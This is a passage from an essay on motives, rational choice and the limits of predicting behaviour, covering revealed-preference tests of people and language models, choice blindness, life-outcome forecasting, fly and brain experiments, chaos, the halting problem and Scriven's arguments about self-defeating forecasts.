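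The test is most demanding when there are few goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In one example with two budgets, the share is about 82 per cent for two goods and 95 per cent for three. They prove that, for a fixed number of choices and under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. To violate GARP, a buyer has to favour relatively expensive goods on enough occasions to complete a cycle, and a buyer who spreads his money at random over hundreds of goods will almost never do so.

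A driver at work chooses among far more things than pies and buns, since he can trade punctuality against comfort, the view, the fireman's good opinion and much else. An observer who knew of a few dozen of his decisions could probably find fixed preferences that fit them all, even if the driver had none.

### Language models as buyers

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of test to four language models. They presented each model with 25 budget choices and repeated the exercise 100 times. They used two tasks, one about risk and one about sharing points with another person.

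| Model | Average index, risk | Average index, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People in comparable experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the last two are small. All four scored far above simulated random choosers, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than people in both tasks.

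The models' scores do not show that they had stronger or clearer motives than the Dutch householders. A machine that always spent half its money on each of two goods would also score 1, because its purchases match those of a buyer trying to maximise the product of the two quantities, but nobody would think the machine wanted anything. *Revealed Rationality* suggests a way of penalising a model for inconsistent choices during training, and a high score from a model trained this way would not be surprising.

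The models' consistency also depended on how Wang and colleagues asked the questions. Llama and Qwen became less consistent when all 25 questions came in a single prompt, or when the model had to pick from a list of answers. A fixed preference about points should not depend on the layout of the questionnaire. Giving a model a role, such as mathematician, did not significantly change its consistency, but in a second set of experiments such roles did change its preferences. The same weights can therefore produce several sets of consistent choices, depending partly on the prompt.

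*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on wording in openly available models. Models asked to divide a sum with someone else usually offered close to half, which suggested an even stronger dislike of inequality than people typically show. They kept more for themselves when the researchers presented the decision differently, for example as a currency exchange. In a more complicated task about accepting or refusing job offers, their choices were harder to fit to any stable preference.

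Cook and colleagues say that language models "don't actually want anything", and use "preferences" for tendencies produced by training. They found references to known results from economics in some models' written reasoning. Such a model may be giving the textbook answer without having any preference about the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that revealed-preference tests make vague claims about models falsifiable, but that the results vary with the prompt, the model and its version, and the subject matter.

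In *Using Language Models to Decipher the Motivation Behind Human Behaviors*, Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025) work in the opposite direction, varying the prompt until a language model plays economic games as people do and then inferring people's motives from the prompts that worked. This may be a good way to find candidate motives. But a prompt that reproduces what someone did shows only that a motive could have led to it, and Alice's bet could have come from either of two opposite motives.

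### A change of taste

Anyone who believes that the driver acted on his preferences at both lunches can easily reply that he liked pies on Monday but had stopped liking them by Tuesday.

This may well be true. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a person's preferences may depend on something the experimenter did not record, such as the time or the person's expectations. The choices will still satisfy GARP if this factor stays fixed, but they may not if it varies. However, if the driver's tastes may change between any two choices, we have to judge each choice alone, and a single choice cannot be inconsistent.

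The change in the driver's taste needs independent evidence, such as a hair he found in Monday's second pie, just as the wish to see the river needed evidence that it had grown stronger overnight. The canteen could also test for a change by bringing back Monday's prices on Wednesday. If he then took two pies and one bun again, a defender would have to say that his taste for pies had returned just as they became expensive, which is possible but begins to look like an excuse. In the Dutch experiment, people made all their choices in a short series, which left less time for real changes of taste than a year of shopping would.

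With a language model, an operator can rule out most of the changes that might explain conflicting choices. The weights don't change between questions, and the operator can put each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers have no influence. If the model's choices still conflict, the cause must be the wording of the questions, some other difference in how the operator ran the model, or randomness in how it picks words. Wang and colleagues normally kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, as a person would remember them, so in their main experiment the circumstances changed from one choice to the next.

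A defender could instead propose a different motive, perhaps that the driver likes to be seen buying whatever is most expensive. This preference is stable and fits both lunches, and because it concerns prices as well as food, the test did not rule it out. It predicts that he will stop favouring pies if they become expensive again when nobody is there to see him. If that prediction also fails, the defender can propose a third motive.

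We can therefore test the claim that the driver had a particular motive if we also assume that the motive was stable and that he was competent to act on it. No such test can refute the claim that he had some motive or other, because that claim doesn't specify the motive or how long it lasted. This makes the general claim closer to a decision about how to describe people than to a discovery about them.

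### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The obvious way to find out why the driver stopped is to ask him, since he knows things about himself that no observer does. If he says he wanted to see the river, we usually believe him. But people can sincerely give reasons that cannot be right.

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment in which they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials they used a conjuring trick to substitute the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. In the rest, they explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected. One man said that he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen was not wearing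 any.

Johansson and Hall named the effect *choice blindness*. The man's liking for earrings cannot have been his motive for choosing a woman without them. He presumably looked at the photograph in his hand and found something that would have explained choosing it. The researchers compared the explanations people gave after a swap with those they gave for their real choices, and found few differences in how confident, detailed or emotional they were, so neither the speaker nor the listener could easily have told which were false.

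The experiment doesn't show that people are usually wrong about their motives. The choices were quick and unimportant, and some participants may have had no clear reason for preferring one face. A man would notice a similar switch if the choice had been to leave his job or his wife. But wanton acts are often quick and unimportant too, so people's explanations may be least reliable for the very acts in dispute. The reasons that language models give for their own answers are open to a similar doubt.

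Armstrong and Mindermann give another reason not to let people's own accounts settle what they want. People's judgments of their own values can change with trivial things such as the order of the questions, so an observer would need to know which answers to trust, and that again requires an assumption about when people are reasonable. An honest answer from the driver would still be evidence, particularly if he gave it before he reached the bridge, when he had no act to explain.

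### The Moorgate crash

On the morning of 28 February 1975, a London Underground train failed to stop at Moorgate station, where the line ended. It ran past the platform at between 30 and 40 miles an hour, still under power, and hit the wall at the end of the tunnel. The driver, Leslie Newson, and 42 passengers died. The official inquiry found no fault with the train and concluded that Newson's actions had caused the crash, but it did not establish why he had failed to stop.

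The driver had not applied the brakes. The train could move only while he held down a safety device called the dead man's handle, and it was still down on impact. Witnesses on the platform saw him sitting upright and facing forward. Some people have suggested that he killed himself, in which case he crashed the train intentionally. Others have suggested that he was distracted, or that a brief neurological disturbance left him unable to act or unaware of where he was. If so, he either meant to stop as usual or had no relevant intention.

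Several facts seem to count against suicide, but only if we assume that Newson still wanted the same things at 8.46, when the train crashed, as he had earlier that morning. His colleagues knew him as a careful driver. He was carrying £270 to buy his daughter a second-hand car after work, and before his shift he had joked with a colleague about leaving enough sugar for his next cup of tea. Assuming that his wishes had not changed would be reasonable for most people on most mornings, but some suicides are sudden.

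He had also overshot platforms on the same line twice that week, which a recurring illness or repeated lapses of attention could explain equally well. The post-mortem found no medical cause. Tests detected alcohol in his blood, but decomposition may have produced it, since rescuers took four days to reach his body in the hot tunnel.

London Underground later installed a system that automatically stops a train if it approaches the end of a line too fast, whether or not the driver means to brake.

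## How much of human behaviour stays unexplained when it is measured

Nobody is likely to find out what Newson wanted as his train entered Moorgate, but with thousands of recorded choices, researchers can measure how much of people's behaviour a theory predicts. The part it fails to predict is the *residual*. The professor in *Erewhon* would say that any residual shows only our ignorance, whereas James would expect some of it to be chance. We can't tell from its size who is right, because a forecaster who knows little about people will leave a large residual whether or not anything determines what they do.

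### Completeness

Suppose the railway company records whether the driver stops on the bridge each morning, and whether the morning is wet or dry. He stops on 30 per cent of dry mornings and 10 per cent of wet ones. A theory that uses only the weather can at best predict those percentages, so it will often be wrong about a particular morning. If the company also records herons, it may find that he stops whenever there is one by the river and never otherwise, which would eliminate the residual without any change in his behaviour.

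We therefore can't judge a theory by its accuracy alone. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55 per cent accuracy is strikingly good for a theory that predicts from past prices whether a share will rise or fall, but dismal for one that predicts the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets.

In a later version, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2021), they define a theory's *completeness* as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that the theory delivers:

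completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best possible error).

Suppose the naive error is 100, the theory's error is 70, and the lowest possible error from the same information is 60. The theory removes 30 of the 40 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is 75 per cent. Yet 70 per cent of the naive error remains, and no theory could remove more than 10 of those 70 points without new information.

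To estimate the lowest possible error, Fudenberg and colleagues use experiments in which many people faced the same questions. They record the average answer to each question in a lookup table, or the most common answer when people choose between actions, and use the table to predict the next person's answer. With enough answers, no theory that uses only the question can predict noticeably better.

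In one experiment, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest certain payment that they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries. The naive guess was the lottery's average payout. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, on which people value gains and losses differently and give some probabilities more weight than they deserve. Measured by average squared error, its completeness was

(103.81 − 68.43) / (103.81 − 65.58) ≈ 0.925.

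The theory therefore predicts almost as well as is possible from the prizes and their probabilities alone, but about two-thirds of the naive error remains.

Much of the remaining error probably comes from differences between the students, who may value the same lottery differently. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by how they had valued five of the lotteries, then predicted their answers to the other 45. The lowest possible error fell to 55.45. The two figures come from slightly different sets of answers, but the fall suggests that part of the apparent noise came from not knowing which kind of student was answering.

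The other experiments concerned simple games and imaginary coin tosses.

| What the theory predicts | Naive error | Theory's error | Best possible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lottery | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Move in a game, set A | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Move in a game, set B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Move in a game, set C | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
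| Last of eight imaginary coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

In the games, two players each choose one of three actions without knowing the other's choice, and the error is the proportion of wrong predictions. The theory supposes that some players think further ahead than others. For these games, it always predicts the action that would pay best against an opponent who chose at random. In set C, that action is much better than the alternatives, and the theory captures nearly everything that can be predicted. In set A, no action is worse than another against every choice the opponent could make, and even the best possible forecaster is wrong 41 per cent of the time. People seem easier to predict when they have a strong reason to do one thing, as Hume's gaoler does.

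In the coin-tossing experiment, people invented strings of eight tosses that were meant to pass for those of a fair coin, and researchers tried to predict the last toss from the first seven. Even the lookup table reduced the naive error by only 2.4 per cent. A theory that people expect heads and tails to even out achieved 14 per cent of that reduction, while counting the heads among the first seven tosses achieved 59 per cent of it. The participants were trying to be unpredictable, and they largely were to a forecaster who saw only their earlier tosses. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that other information, such as how fast people typed, might make them more predictable.

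A theory can also be complete only because it allows any answer to any question. Some version of it will then fit the data as well as the lookup table does. The claim that every act has some motive would score 100 per cent if its defenders could choose the motives after seeing the acts. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a measure based on all the versions a theory allows, not just the one that fits best, so a theory that allows many badly fitting versions gets a lower score.

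### The Fragile Families Challenge

Laboratory games are brief and artificial. In 2017, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues tested how well researchers could predict what would happen to people over several years. They used a study that had followed more than 4,200 families of children born in large American cities around 2000, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Interviewers had visited the families when the children were born and again at ages one, three, five, nine and fifteen.

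*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge used information collected up to the child's age of nine to predict six outcomes at fifteen. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams had 12,942 variables for each family. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for others.

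The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average).

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for every family. The best R² was 0.19 for grades, a little over 0.2 for material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best predictions of grades therefore left 81 per cent of the squared error that comes from predicting the average.

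Even with machine learning and many more variables to draw on, the winning entries did only modestly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity when the child was born, and the fourth was usually an earlier measurement of the outcome.

For rare events, R² is a harsher measure than a count of correct guesses. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, only 6 per cent of the families whose outcomes the teams could see had been evicted. A forecaster who always guessed "no", as with the Luxembourg patients, would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

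Salganik and colleagues had chosen only six outcomes, so others might have been easier to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than guessing the average. The median gain in R² over a one-variable benchmark was 0.01.

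Most of the well-predicted outcomes were physical. The R² for height was 0.62, and a model using only the child's sex and height at nine compared with other children did about as well as the best model. Composite scores, such as one that averages eleven signs of hardship, were easier to predict than single answers (a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02). We would expect this if accidents partly cancel out when answers are combined, as they do in a country's yearly total of crimes.

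These results are weak evidence about whether motives and circumstances determine what people do. Many of the outcomes are not acts by the people studied. Landlords evict families, employers lay off workers, and a child's average grade results from thousands of acts, some of them by teachers. The forecasters also had to predict outcomes six years ahead, whereas the professor's third claim concerns a person's motives, constitution and circumstances when he acts. A fifteen-year-old's decision to skip her homework might be inevitable on the evening she makes it, even though nobody could have predicted it when she was nine.

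Forecasts also depend on what the researchers asked. Cantrell and colleagues cite a comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger set of government records, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. In that case, a direct question about motives was more useful than many facts about circumstances. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* describes using language models to predict, from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, how far the writers would go in education.

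### Why the forecasts of children's grades were wrong

Salganik and several colleagues then went back to some of the families to find out what the forecasts had missed. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes their 114 interviews with members of 40 families. The researchers deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted, and some whose grades had been close to the prediction.

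They divide the error of any forecast into two parts. Suppose four children gave identical answers to every question up to the age of nine, and at fifteen two of them have an average grade of 2 and two have an average of 4. A forecaster has no way to distinguish them, so the best prediction for each is 3. If the model predicts 3.5, its average squared error is

(2.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 1.25.

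Of this, 1 is *irreducible error*, which comes from the variation among children who look identical in the data. The remaining 0.25 is *learning error*, because the model's prediction was half a grade above the children's true average. A better model could remove the learning error, but only different data could reduce the irreducible error. The name "irreducible" is slightly misleading, since the four children don't necessarily differ by chance.

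Lundberg and colleagues found three sources of irreducible error, one of which was events after the children turned nine. Bella had been a happy child, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and her schoolwork suffered. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term that the survey happened to cover, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he got 1.75. His mother stopped him from working there, and his grades recovered.

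Another source of error was facts that the survey could have recorded but didn't. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. She got 3.75, when the model had predicted 3.04. The third source was imprecise measurement. At nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant answer available. She and her mother physically fought, and her mother sometimes called the police, but the answer did not distinguish her from children with much milder problems.

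These stories resemble the professor's first diagnosis, since in each case the forecasters had miscalculated the influences on the child. But the interviews came after the grades were known, so they share some of the weakness of the Menninger study of murderers. Other children presumably lost their fathers or had a computer in the basement and still did well. To reduce the risk of seeing only what they expected, Lundberg and colleagues had someone who did not know the child's grades conduct the main part of each interview. They present the stories as possible explanations, and a story that explains one surprising grade may not help to predict anyone else's.

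They also found no short list of extra questions that would have made the forecasts much better. The facts that mattered were often peculiar to one child, such as a landlord building a basement gym for a boy interested in fitness. Recording more such facts would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because there would be even fewer similar children from whom to learn what each fact meant. If all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, there would have been 2¹²⁹⁴² possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. So nobody can build a lookup table for these families, and without one we don't know how close 0.19 is to the best possible score.

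### Predicting the next choice

Forecasts are much better when they predict the next choice in an experiment from the previous ones. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues observe that most psychological theories cover only one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose but not how they learn or explore. They set out to build a single model to predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment.

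Binz and colleagues further trained an open language model, Llama, on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, is given the instructions and what a participant has done so far, and outputs a probability for each possible next choice. For participants whose data was not used in training, it predicted choices better than the specialised theories in all but one of the experiments they compared. It also predicted choices well when they changed an experiment's story.

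Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a participant actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored about 0.44 and the specialised theories about 0.56, which is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44) instead of 57 per cent (e^−0.56). The specialised theories had therefore failed to capture some regularities in what people do. Centaur still left much of people's behaviour unpredicted, even though the experiments gave them only a few options and the model had a record of what they had just done.

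Centaur's critics mainly dispute what its success shows about the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. They argued that a model can predict people's choices without working as people do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found that when they replaced an experiment's instructions with an order to give one particular answer, Centaur still tended to predict the original participants' choices. It had apparently learned patterns in the data that did not depend on the instructions.

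If so, Centaur can predict a participant's choice without using the participant's goal. Its predictions need not be less accurate as a result, but they explain less about why the participant made that choice. Similarly, regular passengers may know where the driver will stop without knowing why.

### Flies with nothing to look at

Participants in Centaur's experiments always have something to respond to. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tethered fruit flies and measured their attempts to turn, to find out what an animal does when its surroundings stay the same. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* describes the set-up. Some flies flew inside an evenly lit, featureless white drum, where their attempts to turn changed nothing they saw. Other groups saw a single black stripe or a uniform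 pattern of dashes, whose movement they could control.

The flies in the white drum still kept trying to turn. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, a later review, says that their turns had qualitatively the same pattern in time as those of flies with something to see. Maye and colleagues found that the pattern resembled a Lévy flight rather than simple random noise. In a Lévy flight, many short steps come between occasional very long ones, and the movement looks much the same on short and long timescales.

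If nothing in the drum changed, something in the fly must have made the difference between turning at one moment and flying straight at the next. In the terms used for the driver, the variation came from the fly's constitution, not its circumstances. The pattern makes it unlikely that the turns were just disturbances in a machine that otherwise only reacts to what it sees. But it doesn't show whether strict laws produced them, because a random process can also have a pattern, as when a loaded die lands on six more often than on one even though each throw may be random.

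The turns may also have had a purpose. Searching in irregular bursts might help an animal that sees nothing, so turning could be useful to the fly even if no single turn was better than another. The fly would then be like the shopper who wants a tin of soup and takes any one of them.

Flies' behaviour is easier to explain in more natural conditions. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, found that a single number calculated from what a freely flying fly could see explained 93 per cent of its decisions to turn. The white drum had removed this kind of influence. How much of a fly's behaviour appears to come from within therefore depends partly on how much there is around it to respond to.

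The biologist Seymour Benzer put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other, and most of them, but not all, ran to the light. *Predictable or Not?* quotes his report that when he separated the flies that ran from those that did not and tested them again, the same percentage of each group ran as before. The paper suggests that the flies might have some freedom, since a fly whose genes and environment settled its choice should do the same thing both times. But the fly's internal state may also have changed between the tests. It could have been hungrier or more tired the second time, even though its genes and the tube were the same.

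Some differences between flies do last. In 2020, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues published a study of flies walking on a platform between two black stripes that they could not reach. Biologists call this test Buridan's paradigm, after the thought experiment known as Buridan's ass. Some flies walked back and forth between the stripes, others wandered, and individuals kept their habits when the researchers tested them again. Even flies that were nearly genetically identical differed, so genetic differences did not explain the variation.

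Linneweber and colleagues traced differences in how well flies keep their course towards a stripe to a group of nerve cells in the visual system whose wiring differs between the left and right sides of the brain. Flies with more lopsided wiring kept to their course better. When the researchers silenced these cells, the link between wiring and behaviour disappeared, and when they made the wiring more lopsided, flies walked straighter. These experiments are much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

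The flies did not inherit their degree of asymmetry, which arose from what biologists call noise in brain development. A fly's way of walking would look like pure chance to someone who knew only its genes and upbringing, but someone who could see the wiring could partly predict it, because by then the accident had become part of the fly's constitution. The experiment was not designed to show whether the accident was itself undetermined or had causes too small to follow. The wiring predicts only how a fly usually walks, not each turn it makes.

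### Pressing a button for no reason

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) looked for something similar in people. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. They used a stream of letters on a screen to report when they had decided. The researchers could predict each choice from patterns of activity in two brain regions up to seven seconds before the participant reported making it.

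The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. This is evidence that something in the brain favours one button well before people think they have chosen, but the choice may still be open then, because a slight early leaning that later activity can overturn would produce the same result. The leaning may not even be a sign of a decision. In a similar task, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska later predicted presses about equally well from people's previous presses alone. People who try to vary their presses fall into patterns, as they do when they make up a sequence of coin tosses.

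Other researchers have studied when people move instead of which button they press. An electrical signal called the readiness potential builds up over the brain for a second or more before a spontaneous movement. Many scientists took it as a sign that the brain had already begun to prepare the movement. In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that much of it comes from random fluctuations. In their model, a level of activity *x* changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

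(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise,

where *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, just below the threshold for a movement. With noise, it wanders up and down until it happens to cross the threshold, and the person moves.

Researchers see a gradual build-up because they look back from moments when the person moved. If we averaged a river's level over the week before each flood, we would also find a gradual rise, even though the flood may not have been certain at the start of the week. Schurger and colleagues tested the model by asking people to move spontaneously, but to press at once if they heard a click. If the model is right, people should respond faster when their activity happens to be near the threshold as the click sounds, so a similar build-up should come before the fastest responses. They found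 one, and it could not have been preparation for the clicks, because these came at unpredictable times.

On this account, the participants' motives explain why they moved, since they had agreed to take part in the experiment, but fluctuations in the brain explain why they moved when they did. This is a plausible account of picking, and it would also explain why the driver starts drumming his fingers when he does.

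Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between two charities by pressing a button. In some rounds the choice mattered, because the chosen charity could receive a real donation of $1,000. In others it did not, because each charity would receive $500 whichever button they pressed. The readiness potential, a brain signal that precedes voluntary movement, appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered. The brain may therefore reach the two kinds of decision differently, and findings about arbitrary button presses may not apply to decisions people care about. Earlier events may still have settled the choices that mattered, however, because scalp electrodes detect only some brain activity.

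The noise in Schurger's model doesn't have to be chance in James's sense either. It stands for everything that affects *x* but isn't in the model. Better measurements might reveal causes for some of it, as they did for the flies' habits and for some of the Zurich students' disagreements. The professor could fairly be encouraged by such cases. But the extra information didn't explain everything in any of these studies, and none of them shows that more information would.

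## Why an agent can be fully explained and still not be predicted

Even if more information eventually explained every button press, it might not let anyone predict the next one. The professor in *Erewhon* assumes it would, because he thinks that if only one act was possible, someone could have predicted it.

### Hempel's thesis and Scriven's patient

The philosopher Carl Hempel built a similar assumption into his theory of science. He thought that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and facts about the case. Suppose a sealed pipe full of water bursts overnight after the temperature falls far below freezing. We can explain the burst by the fact that water expands with great force when it freezes. Anyone who had known all this the evening before could have used the same argument to predict the burst. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav Hempel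 (1905—1997)*, Hempel thought that explanations and predictions differ only in how we use them. When we explain something, we already accept the conclusion as true, whereas when we predict something, we use the argument to make a convincing case for it. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) distinguished deductive from inductive arguments and applied the distinction to both explanation and prediction.

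Michael Scriven, another philosopher, objected with a medical example. Paresis, a disease that causes dementia and paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, yet she could not have predicted it. Hempel replied that syphilis cannot adequately explain paresis because paresis so rarely follows it. Similarly, nobody can win a lottery without a ticket, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won.

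Each of them is right about a different contrast. The infection explains why this patient developed paresis and his uninfected brother didn't, but not why he developed it and another man with syphilis didn't. The clerk's tablets explained his gambling in the same limited way. Scriven's example therefore shows that a partial explanation need not make the outcome predictable, but it doesn't show this for full explanations, whose stated factors rule out every other outcome. Anyone who knew those factors beforehand and worked out what followed from them could have predicted the act. But a forecaster may be unable to learn the factors precisely enough, finish the calculation in time, or keep the forecast from changing what the agent does.

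### An error that doubles

Suppose a sequence starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each number *x* is followed by 4*x*(1 − *x*). If the first number is 0.3, the second is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 and the third is 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376. Each number is fully explained by the rule and the number before it, and chance plays no part.

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting number as 0.300001, an error of one millionth. After ten steps her forecast is 0.0430 and the true value is 0.0434. After twenty steps the forecast is 0.033 and the true value is 0.942, so the forecast is useless.

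We can see why by writing *x* as sin²*a*, where *a* is an angle. The next number is then

4 sin²*a* (1 − sin²*a*) = 4 sin²*a* cos²*a* = (2 sin *a* cos *a*)² = sin²(2*a*).

Each step doubles the angle, so it also doubles any error in the angle. The error in *x* grows faster at some steps than at others, but on average it roughly doubles too. Twenty doublings multiply an error by 2²⁰, or about 1,050,000, so an error of one millionth becomes as large as the whole range. A measurement ten times as precise would extend the forecast by only three or four steps.

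The forecaster can still predict averages. From almost any starting point, about a fifth of the numbers in a long run will be below 0.1, although she cannot say which ones. Yearly murder totals are predictable in the same way.

Mathematicians call this sensitivity to small errors *chaos*. In his argument about the two cowards, the professor said that the smallest difference between two people may change what they do. If so, a forecaster would have to know a man exactly to predict him, and nobody can measure anything exactly. The professor's defence of the claim that only one act is possible therefore weakens his claim that we could predict it.

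But the example doesn't show that people are chaotic. If we keep halving a number instead, an error in it halves at every step and soon stops mattering. Habits may be more like this. The driver who shuts off steam at the closed halt would probably do so whether he had slept well or badly, so regular passengers can predict him without measuring anything.

### Programs that nobody can foretell

A forecaster with perfect measurements would still have to work out what followed from them. A result dating back to the mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no general procedure can do this for every computer program, even if the only question is whether the program will ever stop.

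The proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as input. Contrary applies the procedure to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text, then runs for ever if the answer is "yes" and stops if the answer is "no". So when Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if the procedure's answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it won't. The procedure is wrong either way, so no procedure can be right about every program.

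Particular programs can still be easy to predict. A program that prints the date and then ends will clearly stop. A forecaster can also learn what any program will do in its first million steps by running a copy. The driver has to decide before the train has crossed the bridge, so predicting him is also a question about a limited number of steps, and Turing's result doesn't rule out an answer.

Time is a more serious problem, because a copy is useless for prediction if it runs more slowly than the original. Computer scientists have proved that, for some questions about what programs do within a time limit, no general method is much faster than running the program. A forecaster who needs an hour to work out what the driver will do in the next minute will finish too late to predict the stop, though her work will still explain it.

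### A driver who defies the forecast

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered an agent who cares more about proving the forecaster wrong than about any difference between the options. The underground man would be one. Suppose the driver is another. Whether the railway company announces that he will stop on the bridge or drive on, he does the opposite, so either announcement would be false however much the company knows about him. Yet his behaviour is easy to explain, because he heard the forecast and wanted to defy it. Scriven notes that programming a computer to do the same would be simple.

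Scriven uses an experiment on himself to answer the objection that an all-knowing company would announce a forecast that the driver could not defy. A forecaster guesses at random whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing forecaster would have announced. If Scriven defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024.

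An onlooker who hears the company's announcement can predict what the driver will do, as long as he isn't trying to defy her too. Even if he is, he can't always defy both of them, because if the company says he will stop and she says he will drive on, one of them must be right.

Scriven argued that keeping the forecast secret might not help the company. If the driver has all the company's information about him and can do the same calculations, he can work out the forecast and do the opposite. The company then has no correct forecast to make. Scriven applied the argument to God as well, who could know what we will do only by keeping some of his knowledge from us or by taking away our ability to defy a prediction. He concluded that determinism should mean that we could explain every act afterwards, not that every act is predictable in principle.

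In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that this argument tacitly assumes the company and the driver can both finish their calculations. The company has to calculate what the driver will do, while the driver has to reproduce the company's calculation, which is partly about him. How much work each must do therefore depends on how much the other does. Suppose, for example, that the company can finish only if it has more time than the driver, and the driver can finish only if he has more time than the company. Then they cannot both finish. If only the company finishes, the driver never learns the forecast and it comes true. If the company doesn't finish, it has to guess.

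Lewis and Richardson concede that for every possible forecaster there is a possible agent whom that forecaster couldn't predict. But it doesn't follow that a single agent could be unpredictable to every forecaster, because a forecaster with more time might predict him. Letting the agent calculate for as long as he likes doesn't help, because the forecaster could do the same, and then perhaps neither would ever finish.

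This is a good reply to Scriven's claim about secret forecasts, but it does not affect his point about announced forecasts, because a driver who has heard the forecast has nothing left to calculate.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Most people don't try to refute forecasts, but forecasts can still change what they do. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani argued that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Their example was a market price, and Herbert Simon published a similar argument about elections the same year.

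Suppose that people are less inclined to vote the more they expect others to, so that turnout is 80 per cent minus half the forecast. A forecast of 80 per cent will produce a turnout of 40, and a forecast of 40 will produce a turnout of 60. A forecast *F* comes true if

*F* = 80 − *F*/2, so 1.5*F* = 80 and *F* ≈ 53.3.

If people respond the same way at every election, a forecaster could find this number by trial and error. Suppose she first announces 40 per cent and then always announces the turnout at the previous election. The turnouts will be 60, 50, 55, 52.5 per cent and so on. Her error halves each time, whereas in the chaotic example it doubled.

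A correct forecast must exist if turnout varies with the forecast without sudden jumps. Turnout cannot be below 0 when the forecast is 0, or above 100 when the forecast is 100. The unbroken curve of turnout against the forecast must therefore meet the line where the two are equal.

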